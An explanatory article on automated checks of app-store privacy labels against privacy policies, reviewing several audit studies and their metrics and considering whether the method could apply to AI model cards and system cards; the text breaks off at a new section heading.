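# Checking app privacy labels against privacy policies, and whether the method works for AI model cards and system cards

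## What are privacy labels, privacy policies, model cards and system cards?

A privacy label is a short, fixed-format statement of what an app does with personal data. The app's developer fills it in, and it appears on the app's page in Apple's App Store or on Google Play. The developer also publishes a privacy policy, a long free-text document on how it handles personal data. The two documents should agree because they describe the same data practices, and researchers have written software that compares them and reports where they differ.

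AI developers publish similar documents. A model card describes one trained model: its intended use, its training data, how well it performs and where it fails. A system card describes an AI model or product as released, with its safeguards and safety tests. Like privacy labels and policies, these documents come from the developer and overlap, so the same kind of software might be able to check them. That depends a good deal on what each format contains and what a reader can conclude when an item is missing.

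### The two app-store labels

Apple announced its privacy label in June 2020 and has required one with every new app and update since that December. *ATLAS*, a study of the App Store by Jain, Rodriguez and colleagues, divides the label into four parts. The developer picks the types of data the app collects from a list and gives the purpose of each, such as analytics or third-party advertising. The developer also states whether the data is "linked to you", meaning tied to the user's account, device or details such as a phone number, and whether it is "used to track you". Tracking has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. In Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store*, it covers combining the app's data with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline properties for advertising, and passing data to a broker. A company that builds a detailed profile of its users from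 its own app alone, for its own use, does not "track" them in this sense.

Apple's list had 32 data types when Jain and colleagues collected their data in January 2023. AppleInsider reported that Apple later added head movement, hand movement and the user's surroundings for its Vision Pro headset, and Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* lists 35 types. Software built around the older list has no categories for the three new types.

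Google announced its version, the Data safety section, in May 2021 and launched it on 26 April 2022, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Privacy Labels for Google Play Apps* (2022). Developers had until 20 July 2022 to complete the form. It has 14 categories of data, such as location, messages and financial info, which are divided into 38 types. Google's two main questions are whether the app "collects" or "shares" each type. Google defines collecting as sending data off the user's device, and sharing as transferring it to a third party.

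The two companies attach different exemptions to these words. If a weather app sends the user's location to a server to fetch the forecast and keeps nothing, it has not collected the location under Apple's rules. Under Google's rules, the developer must report the collection on the form, but Google leaves it off the store page. Google's most consequential exemption is that transfers to "service providers" do not count as sharing. These are companies that process data on the developer's behalf and on its instructions, so a cloud host can hold the data of every user of an app whose label lists no sharing.

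A label also covers more than one version of an app. Google asks developers to describe what the app does across all versions and regions combined, and Apple asks for one label covering both the free and paid versions. Some users will therefore see data types on the label that the app never collects from them.

Neither Apple nor Google vouches for the accuracy of privacy labels. Apple tells users that the information is "self-reported by the developer". Google tells developers that its review process "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of what they declare. Google does act on discrepancies it notices, and can block an app's updates or remove the app. Developers can also pay for an independent security review and advertise it on the app's store page, but Google warns users that this review does not verify the Data safety declaration either. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun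 and Bello, 2026), a study of about 6,000 Android apps, concludes that nobody systematically checks the label against the policy, or either one against the app's behaviour.

### The privacy policy

Both stores require a link to a privacy policy, and Google also requires the policy inside the app. Most jurisdictions require one by law. The policy is usually on the developer's website and states which data the developer processes, for what purposes, with which partners and on what legal basis. Beyond that, it has no fixed form. When Khatun and Bello chose policies to test their software on, they deliberately included some of under 300 words and some of over 10,000. Jain and colleagues found that developers also reuse one policy for several apps, so a policy may describe data that a particular app never processes.

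A privacy policy can disclose much more than a label, as with the ChatGPT app for Android. Khatun and Bello report that the app's label listed one category of shared data, "Device or other IDs". OpenAI's policy at the time described account details, payment data, user content, device logs and cookies, and said that the company may share personal information with vendors for hosting, analytics, security and customer support. The label and policy can be compatible, because Google's exemption for service providers may cover all those vendors, but a user who read only the label would not have learned about them.

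Most users look only at the label. Jain and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe privacy policies as long, complex documents that people seldom read. Labels came about as a remedy for this, but if a label leaves something out, few users will open the policy and notice.

### The model card and the system card

The model card is older than either app-store label. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The paper compared this record to the datasheets that come with electronic components and give their performance under different test conditions. Machine learning had no equivalent, and people were discovering serious faults only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face.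 She and her collaborators later showed that the error rates of these systems differed sharply between demographic groups.

The proposed card has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, meaning the groups and conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses are the core of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex together, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. They wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

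But a model usually reaches the public with an interface, filters, instructions and often other models. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises throughout the chain from data to product. Meta has published 22 such cards for general readers, on subjects like how Instagram ranks posts. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) separates the two formats because if a developer adds web browsing to a product without changing the model, the model card may remain accurate while the risks change.

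Developers use the names loosely. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, which its index page, *Model cards*, describes as "simple, structured overviews", but one entry covers a group of audio products. Anthropic publishes system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 fits the definition well, since it describes one underlying model in two configurations with different safeguards. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces its subject simply as a large language model. Readers also mix the terms. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, has "system card" in its title and "200+ page model card" in its opening lines. Microsoft uses neither name and publishes "Transparency Notes", which Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard as equivalent to system cards.

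With apps, the label is always the short document and the privacy policy is usually the long one. With AI models, the "card" may itself be the long document. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, is 319 pages long by the count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anyone who wants to copy the app method must therefore first decide which document to treat as the label.

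The contents of model cards and system cards vary as much as their names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models. Meta's for Llama 4 covered environmental footprint and community governance at length, xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and misuse, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing. The paper also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names across all the documentation it analysed. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. By contrast, Google Play labels use the same 14 categories for every app.

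### Mismatch, omission and contradiction

To compare two documents, software first translates both into a schema, a fixed list of items such as Google's 14 categories. A mismatch is any item on which the two documents differ. It is an omission if one document reports the item and the other does not mention it, and a contradiction if their statements about it cannot both be true.

Khatun and Bello recorded that the Google Play label for Bluesky, a social network, listed email addresses, user IDs, photos, app activity, device IDs and crash data as collected. Their software also found direct messages and payment information in Bluesky's privacy policy. The label omitted both, although Google has a category for each.

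Khatun and Bello give the video app MX Player as an example of a contradiction. Its policy describes analytics and advertising partners that collect information about the user's installed apps and support profiling, while its store page can display "No data shared with third parties". Both statements could be true if every partner counted as a service provider. But as Khatun and Bello read Google's guidance, companies that pool data from many customers to build advertising profiles don't count. The contradiction is therefore likely but not certain, and it depends on a definition of "service provider" that appears in neither document.

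An omission from an AI model card can be harmless if the card openly refers readers to another card for the details. On training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states only that the model builds on Gemini 3 Pro and that the details are in the Gemini 3 Pro card. Software that compared the two cards item by item would record this harmless omission. Google DeepMind (2026) does much the same in its card for the robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2, which names an additional type of training data and refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the rest.

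A saved copy of a system card can contradict the current version on a small point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, originally listed "max effort" as Fable 5's best setting on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high effort" and recorded the change in a changelog.

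### What a missing item means

In a privacy label, a missing item counts as a "no". Google's form asks developers to select every type of data their app collects or shares, and they must submit it even if the app collects nothing. Apple states an empty label explicitly. On its page of labels for its own apps, the entry for Chess reads, "The developer does not collect any data from this app." The "no" holds only under the store's definitions and exemptions, but it is the developer's answer to the store's question. If an app has no label at all, the developer may not have answered, because the app may not have been updated since December 2020.

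Privacy policies are less clear-cut because no form prompts the developer for each category. A policy that never mentions health data may come from a developer who collects none or from one who wrote carelessly. Khatun and Bello score both cases 0, as they would an outright denial. They score labels the same way, so the scores alone cannot distinguish an omission, such as Bluesky's missing categories, from a contradiction, such as MX Player's "No data shared". Both appear as 1 for the policy and 0 for the label.

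Readers usually can't infer a "no" from an item missing from a model card. Mitchell and colleagues did not intend their list of sections to be complete. They noted that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. A developer can follow the template faithfully and still leave out most of what a checker would look for. In Mamirov and colleagues' sample of Hugging Face model cards, roughly a third had nothing on safety evaluation and over 80% had nothing on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Some of those developers surely ran no safety tests. Others may have run them and published the results elsewhere or kept them private, and readers can't tell which from the card. The AI Research Center asks developers to distinguish findings they withheld from evaluations they never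 performed.

The same ambiguity affects people who score AI documentation by hand. The *Google Transparency Report*, a score sheet from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives Google 0 for disclosing the top five sources of data from its own products and services that went into building the model. The 0 means that Google did not disclose the sources, and is not evidence that Google used no such data. A checker for model cards therefore needs a third value, "not stated", in addition to yes and no.

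## How does an automated check of a label against a policy work?

Most of the work in an automated check is processing the policy, because the label is already a list that a short script can read from the store page. Khatun and Bello compared labels with policies for 6,051 Android apps. Their software follows the usual stages of collecting both documents, extracting data types from the policy, sorting them into Google's 14 categories and comparing the result with the label.

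### Collecting the labels and policies

In August and September 2025, Khatun and Bello collected about 10,000 entries from Google Play by searching for many kinds of app, including games, banking apps and password managers. They used searches instead of the store's popularity charts to get a broad mix, and their apps range from 1,000 to 500 million downloads. For each app, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages in bulk) saved the label and followed the link to the privacy policy. It then removed menus and other boilerplate but kept headings, lists and tables, which help show what belongs together.

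Some links marked "privacy policy" lead to marketing pages or generic homepages, so Khatun and Bello inspected the links and discarded these. After also removing duplicates, they had 9,162 apps and found no policy link for 3,111 of them. That is about a third, which is surprising because Google requires a link. In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on popular games and found no link for only 1.52%. Less popular apps may comply less often, or Khatun and Bello's crawler may have missed some links.

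Even when a link works, the software may not get the policy. About 29% of Silva and colleagues' policy downloads failed because websites refused the request or sent incomplete pages. The team then checked the 50 lowest-scoring games by hand. For 38% of them, the link led to a page where readers had to click further to reach the policy, sometimes after choosing a language or region. Software that reads only the first page finds no data types, so the policy appears to omit everything on the label. Another link, for a game with over 50 million downloads, led to one of Google's own guideline pages. A filter that only looks for privacy-related words could easily accept such a page as a policy.

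A language model can do some of this filtering. In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model the whole page and first ask it whether the page contains a privacy policy. Their crawler uses a method that finds the policy for roughly 90% of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US firms. Small app developers' policies are probably harder to find.

### Turning a policy into a list

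For the extraction, Khatun and Bello adapted Privacify, a system built to summarise policies for ordinary users (Woodring, Perez and Ali-Gombe, 2024, *Enhancing privacy policy comprehension through Privacify*). The software cuts each policy into chunks of 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neighbouring chunks overlap by 100 tokens so that a sentence at the boundary does not get lost. A policy of 10,000 words makes about five chunks. The language model processes each chunk separately, and the software then merges the results.

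The model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Khatun and Bello set its temperature to zero, so it always picks the most probable next token and gives nearly the same answer on every run.

Chunking can lose information. A policy may define "usage information" on one page and name the companies that receive it several pages later, and a model that processes one page at a time cannot connect the two. The merging step is meant to restore such connections, but it has only the partial results. The model does not require such small chunks. Silva and colleagues use it with a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for almost any policy.

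The prompt calls for one list of the data types the app collects and another of those it shares with third parties. For Bluesky, the social network whose label omitted messages and payment data, the first list has 47 phrases. Several are duplicates, such as "birth date", "birthday" and "date of birth". Others are too vague to be very useful, such as "generated content". One phrase covers personal information "you provide with your application" and may well be about job applicants rather than users of the app.

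Bluesky's list of shared data has 46 phrases and repeats nearly all of the first list, including passwords and passport numbers. The company probably doesn't routinely give these to third parties. More likely, the policy has a general sentence about sharing, and the software applied it to everything.

The check then has to sort the phrases into Google's 14 categories, which can be difficult. "Contacts" in Google's scheme means the people in the user's address book, while the user's own phone number belongs under "Personal info". An IP address is harder to place because Google wants developers to declare any location they infer from it, and a policy that mentions IP addresses may not state whether the developer does this. Some phrases have no obvious category. Khatun and Bello give passwords, fingerprints and Social Security numbers as examples. The privacy policy of the weather app AccuWeather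 lists passwords among the data it collects at sign-in, but Google's form has no entry for them.

Language models also make clerical errors at this stage. Silva and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B batches of 20 phrases and asked for 20 categories in the same order. It failed to return a usable one-to-one answer for 43.7% of the phrases, and it sometimes invented categories, such as "cookies". GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, failed on 22.3%. The team solved this by training a much smaller classifier on the successful answers. The classifier has to pick one category from a fixed list for each phrase, so it can't skip phrases or invent categories, though it can still pick the wrong category.

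Each document ends up with 28 yes-or-no entries, one for collection and one for sharing in each of the 14 categories. Unlike Khatun and Bello's software, Tang and colleagues' software distinguishes between denying a practice and not mentioning it, by marking statements such as "we do not share" as negations.

### How accurate is the extraction?

Khatun and Bello tested their software on 100 apps. They chose 60 to cover 12 store categories and 20 for their unusually high or low ratings and install counts. The last 20 had policies that were very short, very long, or full of references to third parties or general phrases about sharing. One of the researchers read all 100 policies and marked which categories of data each one reported as collected or shared.

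For collection, 91.4% of the categories that the software reported were also in the researcher's annotations (precision), and it found 93.0% of the categories the researcher had marked (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 92.2%. For sharing, precision was 89.9%, recall was 92.1% and F1 was 91.0%. Mistral-7B, the model that Privacify originally used, scored a little lower, with an F1 of 90.0% for collection and 87.8% for sharing.

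These scores are good, but the answer key also contains errors. A second person independently annotated 40 of the policies and agreed with the first on 90% of the entries (Cohen's kappa 0.78). The two settled their differences by discussion. If careful readers disagree on one entry in ten, it is hard to tell how many of the software's remaining "errors" are real.

Larger models do not automatically score higher. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a well-known set of website policies with expert annotations. Precision averaged 81.8% for collection and 91.4% for sharing, and recall was about 71% for both. Aryal and colleagues consider these scores comparable to the agreement between human annotators. The scores don't show that the larger models are worse, because the models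 had to label specific pieces of text, which is harder than answering yes or no for 14 broad categories.

Khatun and Bello tested the extraction but not the mismatches that the software then reports. In *PolicyGapper*, Ferrari, Habbati and colleagues (2026) checked the reported omissions by hand and found a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.77, so about one in four of the omissions their software reported was a false alarm. *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, which published Khatun and Bello's paper, gave that paper's code and data its "Reproduced" rating. That is reassuring about the calculations, but a rerun would repeat any mistakes in the extraction.

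### Comparing the two lists

Several methods reduce the comparison to a number, and they can give quite different impressions of the same app. For example, an invented app might have a policy that lists six categories of collected data and a label that lists four. The last column of the table shows Khatun and Bello's sensitivity weight for each category.

| Category | Policy | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
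| Personal info | yes | yes | 3 |
| Photos and videos | yes | yes | 3 |
| Device or other IDs | yes | yes | 3 |
| Location | yes | no | 3 |
| Financial info | yes | no | 3 |
| Messages | yes | no | 3 |
| App activity | no | yes | 2 |
| Health and fitness; Audio files; Contacts; Web browsing | no | no | 3 each |
| Files and docs | no | no | 2 |
| Calendar; App info and performance | no | no | 1 each |

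**Consistency** is the simplest measure:

consistency = categories on which the documents agree / all categories

The app's label and policy agree on ten of the 14 categories, three that both report and seven that neither reports. The app's consistency is 10/14, or 0.71, and its mismatch rate is 4/14, or 0.29.

Most of that agreement comes from categories that neither document mentions. Suppose another app's policy reports four categories and its label reports none. The documents still agree on the ten categories that neither reports, so this app also scores 0.71.

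A consistency check can also miss omissions within a category. Bluesky's label lists only email addresses and user IDs under "Personal info", while its policy also lists names, phone numbers, gender and government identifiers. The two still match because each gets a "yes" for the category as a whole.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

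The expected agreement is the agreement we would see if the policy's six "yes" entries and the label's four fell on categories at random. For a given category, the chance of both documents having a "yes" would be 6/14 × 4/14, or 0.122, and the chance of both having a "no" would be 8/14 × 10/14, or 0.408. These add up to 0.531, allowing for rounding. Kappa is then (0.714 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.39. The app with the blank label gets a kappa of exactly 0, which is a much fairer description of it than 0.71.

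But kappa depends on both how often the documents agree and how common "yes" and "no" are. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares two pairs of raters, each agreeing on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair that gives "yes" and "no" about equally often, but only 0.32 for the pair that mostly answers "yes". Kappa can also rise when raters lean in opposite directions. In two of the paper's examples with 60% agreement, it is 0.13 when both raters favour "yes" and 0.26 when they favour different answers. Comparisons of labels with policies are prone to both effects, because most entries are "no" and policies report more than labels do.

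Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which is more stable in such cases. But it gives the app with the blank label a score of 0.71, the same as plain consistency does, which is a serious drawback for a label check. Kappa's sensitivity to rare answers is useful here because the rare answer, "yes", is the one users care about.

Kappa is also unreliable for a single app, because 14 entries are too few. Adding location to the invented app's label would raise kappa from 0.39 to 0.55. Khatun and Bello calculate it over the entries of all their apps together, which makes it more reliable.

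**The two directional ratios** come from Silva and colleagues. They ignore the categories that neither document reports and keep the two kinds of omission apart:

share of the policy that the label repeats = categories in both / categories in the policy

share of the label that the policy supports = categories in both / categories in the label

For the invented app, the label includes 3 of the 6 items the policy reports (0.50), and the policy includes 3 of the 4 items the label reports (0.75). Consistency and kappa would stay the same if the two documents were swapped, so they can't show which one is less complete.

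The ratios also have limitations. The second ratio is undefined (0/0) when a label is blank, and can only be 0 or 1 when a label has a single entry. The first ratio falls if a developer writes one broad policy for a website and a dozen apps, even if every label is accurate.

Khatun and Bello also use cosine similarity, which treats each document as a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. With yes-or-no entries, it is the square root of the product of the two directional ratios, or 0.61 for the invented app. They apply it to the words for data types rather than the 14 categories, so developers who use different words for the same thing probably get lower scores.

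**The sensitivity-weighted score** is meant to show how serious the mismatches are:

score = total weight of the mismatched categories / total weight of all categories

The weights add up to 36. The invented app has mismatches on location, financial info and messages, worth 3 points each, and on app activity, worth 2. Its score is 11/36, or 0.31. Khatun and Bello call a score below 0.30 low risk, from 0.30 to just under 0.70 medium, and 0.70 or more high, so this app is just inside the medium tier.

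It is there only because its label lists app activity and its policy does not. Without that mismatch, the score would be 9/36, or 0.25, and the app would be low risk. A label that lists more than the policy can make an app look riskier.

The score also depends much more on how many categories disagree than on which ones. Ten of the 14 categories have the maximum weight, so the weights do little to separate serious omissions from minor ones. An app that hid its collection of health data but was otherwise consistent would score 3/36, or 0.08. To reach the high tier, an app needs mismatches in at least nine categories.

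Khatun and Bello calculate this score separately for collection and sharing and then combine the two:

overall score = 0.6 × sharing score + 0.4 × collection score

Sharing counts for more because it gives the data to another company. Suppose the invented app's policy reports sharing personal info and device IDs, but its label reports no sharing. The sharing score is 6/36, or 0.17, and the overall score is 0.22. The app is back in the low tier, although its label omits three sensitive categories the app collects and both categories the app shares.

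### What the check found in 6,051 apps

Khatun and Bello checked 84,714 entries for collection and the same number for sharing. They found mismatches in 33.1% of the collection entries and 31.1% of the sharing entries. Most were categories that appeared in the policy but not in the label, which made up 23.7% of all collection entries and 26.0% of all sharing entries. Categories that appeared only in the label made up 9.5% of collection entries and 5.0% of sharing entries.

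Labels and policies agree slightly more often on sharing (68.9%) than on collection (66.9%), but kappa is lower for sharing (about 0.16) than for collection (about 0.31) because few labels report any sharing. The mismatch rates and kappa imply that both documents report the category in about 21% of collection entries but only about 7% of sharing entries. Around nine-tenths of the agreement on sharing therefore comes from categories that neither document mentions. The same figures imply that labels include nearly half of the collection that policies report, but only about a fifth of the sharing.

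For over 90% of the apps, the label omitted at least one category of collected data that the policy reported, and for 92.6% it omitted at least one category of shared data. The averages are more informative, because an app counts toward those percentages if its label omits even one of 14 categories. On average, a label omitted three or four of the categories that the policy reported for collection, and three or four for sharing. The reverse was less common, with 64.8% of policies omitting at least one category of collected data that was on the label and 35.4% omitting at least one category of shared data.

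Mismatch rates varied a good deal between categories. The six worst for each were:

| Collection | Mismatch | Sharing | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | 51.6% | Personal info | 72.0% |
| Location | 51.1% | Device or other IDs | 55.1% |
| App activity | 49.0% | Location | 49.6% |
| App info and performance | 44.0% | App info and performance | 46.9% |
| Financial info | 43.9% | App activity | 41.5% |
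| Messages | 41.1% | Financial info | 41.4% |

Personal info stands out because in 69.6% of apps, the policy reported sharing it and the label did not. Google's exemption for service providers and the software's treatment of vague sentences about sharing probably affect this category most, since nearly every policy mentions names or email addresses.

App activity shows the opposite pattern. In 39.9% of apps, the label disclosed its collection but the policy did not. Developers may have forgotten to include it in their policies. The software may also sometimes fail to match the terms, because Google's form asks about "app interactions" while a policy may refer to "log data" or "usage information".

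The low-risk tier held 49.6% of the apps, the medium tier 49.1%, and the high-risk tier 1.3%. Khatun and Bello varied sharing's weight in the overall score from 40% to 70%, and more than 90% of the apps stayed in the same tier. The sensitivity weights make almost no difference to the averages. For collection, the mean weighted score was 33.0% and the unweighted mismatch rate was 33.1%. For sharing, the two were 31.3% and 31.1%.

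Wearables, communication apps, sleep trackers and remote desktop tools had some of the highest average scores. Khatun and Bello suggest that apps with constant access to users or their devices are more prone to inconsistent disclosure. That is plausible, but they divided the store into 419 categories, with an average of about 14 apps with a policy in each, so some categories would rank near the top by chance. Popularity did not seem to matter, as high scores appeared at every level of ratings and downloads.

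The 3,111 apps without a policy link could not be compared with a policy, but the developers of almost a quarter of them reported on the label that the app shares data and also that it collects none. GlobeOne, an app from a Philippine telecoms company, listed location, personal info and device IDs as possibly shared, under a summary that read "No data collected". Khatun and Bello call this logically inconsistent. Google's definitions do allow it in one unusual case. An app that passes data directly to another app on the same phone shares the data without collecting it, because the data has not left the device. Some 760 apps are unlikely to all work this way, and many of their developers probably misunderstood the form.

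## How often do app labels and policies disagree?

Published estimates of the share of apps whose label disagrees with their policy range from about 40% to over 90%. Khatun and Bello found that over 90% of labels omitted something, which is near the top of that range. The studies used different methods on different stores, but much of the spread comes from what each counted as a disagreement.

### Mozilla's review of 40 apps

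In February 2023, less than a year after Google launched its labels, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels and policies of 40 Google Play apps by hand. According to MediaPost's *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies*, these were the 20 most popular free apps and the 20 most popular paid ones. Mozilla graded each label "Poor", "Needs Improvement" or "OK".

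TechRadar reported that 16 of the 40 apps reviewed were rated "Poor", including Facebook, Minecraft and Twitter, and only six "OK". Three had no label, and the remaining 15, among them Gmail and WhatsApp, were rated in between. The disagreement rate is therefore 40% if only major discrepancies count, and nearly 80% if any discrepancy counts. Silva and colleagues cite the review for a rate of nearly 40%, while *Comparing Privacy Label Disclosures of Apps Published in both the App Store*, by Rodriguez, Jain and colleagues, cites it for nearly 80%.

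Mozilla announced that the labels of nearly 80% of the apps were "false or misleading". That claim is stronger than the comparison supports, because a label can differ from a policy and still be accurate. Google told The Record that Mozilla had confused company-wide policies with what developers had declared about individual apps. Google had a stake in the results, since several of its own apps got the middle grade, but its objection is reasonable and also applies to the automated studies.

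### ATLAS and the problem of learning from labels

In January 2023, Jain and colleagues collected 354,725 iOS apps for ATLAS. They took nearly all the apps that Apple listed as popular and a large random sample of the rest. Of these apps, 40.3% linked directly to an English-language privacy policy. Most of the other links led to pages such as homepages and error pages. Privacy labels were available for 62.5% of the apps, and 29.6% had both a label and a policy.

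Jain and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of Apple's 32 data types to predict from a policy's text whether the app's label would list that type. Expert annotation is slow, so they treated the developers' own labels as the right answers for training. They tried six kinds of model and kept the best one for each data type. Logistic regression, the simplest of the six, did almost as well as the more complex models.

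The method is circular because the classifier learned from the same labels that the study set out to check. Suppose most developers whose policies mention advertising partners forget to put device IDs on their labels. The classifier would learn to associate those policies with labels that omit device IDs, so it wouldn't flag the omission. It can detect a label that is unusual for its policy, but not a mistake that most developers make.

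Jain and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with importance sampling, which means choosing the examples most likely to have correct labels. It worked as follows for each data type:

1. The software took a random sample of policies and grouped those with similar wording.
2. A statistical test determined whether "yes" or "no" labels clearly dominated each group. If 20 similar policies had labels that listed the user's name and five did not, the five were probably mistakes. The software ignored groups with no clear majority.
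3. The software then drew a larger pool of policies and kept those closest to the centres of the groups, half of them "yes" and half "no". This gave 1,000 policies for training, 150 for choosing between models and 150 for the final test.

This helps with scattered mistakes but not with mistakes that most similar developers make, because those become the majority answer of their group.

The classifiers averaged 91.3% accuracy on the test policies. That probably overstates their accuracy on other policies, because the team chose test policies in a way that favoured typical wording and typical labels. The score also measures agreement with developers' labels, and no human reader checked whether the classifiers' output matched the policies.

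Jain and colleagues audited 61,596 apps, excluding those whose policies were used to build the classifiers. They counted a data type as present in a policy if the classifier gave it a probability above 75%, absent if below 25%, and inconclusive otherwise. They found at least one possible discrepancy in 88.0% of the apps, with an average of 5.32 per app. Most were data types that appeared in the policy but not on the label, which averaged 4.70 per app. Data types that appeared on the label but not in the policy averaged 0.62, though this was common for some financial data. Among apps whose labels listed credit information, 62.4% had policies that did not seem to mention it.

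Some of these discrepancies are surely classifier errors. A prediction that differed from the label counted as a classifier error in the test but as a possible discrepancy in the audit. Predictions differed from labels 8.7% of the time in the test and about 17% in the audit (5.32 of 32 data types). The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the test had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels and the audit left out uncertain predictions. Still, the gap between them is much smaller than readers might expect from the headline figure of 88.0%.

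### Apps that report collecting nothing

Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, avoided the circularity by using a separate dataset, OPP-115, which contains 115 website privacy policies that law students annotated paragraph by paragraph. The team used it to further train PrivBERT, a language model already trained on about a million privacy policies.

The software first picks out the paragraphs in a privacy policy about collecting or sharing data. Other classifiers then determine whether each paragraph affirms or denies the practice, whether the data identifies the user, the type of data and its purpose. A fixed table converts the results into Apple's terms, so collecting identifiable data becomes "Data Linked to You".

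The classifiers were good at finding the relevant paragraphs (average F1 0.93) and somewhat worse at telling affirmations from denials (0.84). For the hardest data types, F1 was only 0.67. OPP-115 is old and its policies come from websites, so the researchers also checked 25 samples from recent app policies by hand for each classifier output. At least 20 of the 25 were correct for every output.

In the version of their paper published in 2024, Ali and colleagues analysed 474,669 iOS apps, of which 172,924 had the label "Data Not Collected". They report that 97% of these had a policy indicating otherwise. But they calculated that figure by subtracting the 4,359 apps in whose policies the software found a statement that no data is collected, so the 97% includes any app whose policy is merely unclear.

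A stricter count would include only policies that describe collecting data linked to the user. The paper's table of results lists 131,310 of these, or 76% of the apps whose labels list no data collection. (The text gives 84%, but the count behind that figure is larger than the total number of such apps.) The software found linked collection in the policies of 88% of the apps whose labels do report it, which is only 12 percentage points higher, so an app's policy reveals little about whether its label will be empty.

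The gap was even wider for paid apps. Only 4% had a label that reported linked data, against 75% whose policies described it.

Some of the gaps between labels and policies probably come from translating the policies' categories into Apple's. The software found "Browsing History" linked to users in 212,121 policies, but only 658 of those apps listed it on their labels. Apple uses the term for browsing outside the app, but the translation table applies it whenever a third party collects data on "user online activities", which could include activity inside the app.

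### Two audits of Google Play

In *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023) studied about 346,000 apps from Google Play and 343,000 from the App Store. They also started from OPP-115, but added annotations for label items missing from its original scheme, such as Apple's "Sensitive Info". They concluded that at least 40% of apps had labels inconsistent with their privacy policies.

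In Khandelwal and colleagues' more detailed results, the rate of disagreement depends heavily on the direction of the comparison. Among Google Play apps whose labels reported collecting data, 5% had a policy that mentioned no collection, and the equivalent rate for sharing was 6%. In the other direction, where the policy reported a practice and the label did not, the rates were over 55%. They mostly set those cases aside because one policy may cover several products.

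The level of detail compared affected the mismatch rate just as much. Few policies failed to mention sharing altogether, but many failed to mention sharing a specific kind of data that was on the label. This mismatch rate was 89% for location and 82% for device IDs. A policy that says only that it shares "personal information" would count as mentioning sharing, but not as mentioning location or device IDs.

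These studies all predate the use of large language models for this kind of audit. PrivPRISM, which Silva and colleagues published in March 2026, combines the older approach with the newer one. It uses an encoder, a model that reliably sorts passages into fixed categories. It also uses a decoder, which writes text one word at a time, as chatbots do, and is better than an encoder at pulling out details that can be worded in many ways.

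The decoder, Llama 3.1 8B, finds the headings so that the software can divide the policy into sections and paragraphs. The encoder, a version of PrivBERT, then assigns each paragraph to one of 12 categories, such as first-party collection or third-party sharing. The decoder quotes the words that support this choice so that a person can check it. For the relevant paragraphs, the decoder also extracts the type of data, the purpose, what happens to the data, how long the developer keeps it and who receives it. Finally, the software sorts the data types and purposes into categories based on Google's form.

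On OPP-115, the encoder's precision was 94% for collection and 96% for sharing, but its recall was only 74% and 66%. This is partly because it gives each paragraph a single category, so it misses one when a paragraph covers both. Its recall was much higher when the team checked 50 app policies by hand, at 91% for collection and 95% for sharing.

Silva and colleagues paired 3,400 privacy policies for popular games with app labels, and about 53% of the pairs did not match perfectly. For other apps, the figure was about 61% of 1,254 pairs. The paper reports these percentages as shares of 7,770 games and 1,711 other apps, but some apps shared a policy, and the team compared each policy only with the label of its most downloaded app.

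On average, the games' labels listed only 24% of the collected data items in their policies, while the policies supported 82% of those on the labels. For sharing, the averages were 21% and 69%. The low averages seem inconsistent with nearly 47% of the pairs matching perfectly, since those pairs would score 100% and alone bring every average to nearly 47%. The team may have left some pairs out of the averages, such as those where neither document reported anything. In that case, many of the "perfect" matches would be pairs with nothing to compare, and the 53% figure would make the labels look better than they are.

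The 53% figure also doesn't take purposes into account. Even when a game's label and policy listed the same data, they seldom gave the same purpose for it. For location data used in advertising, they agreed in only 8% of cases.

### One app, two labels

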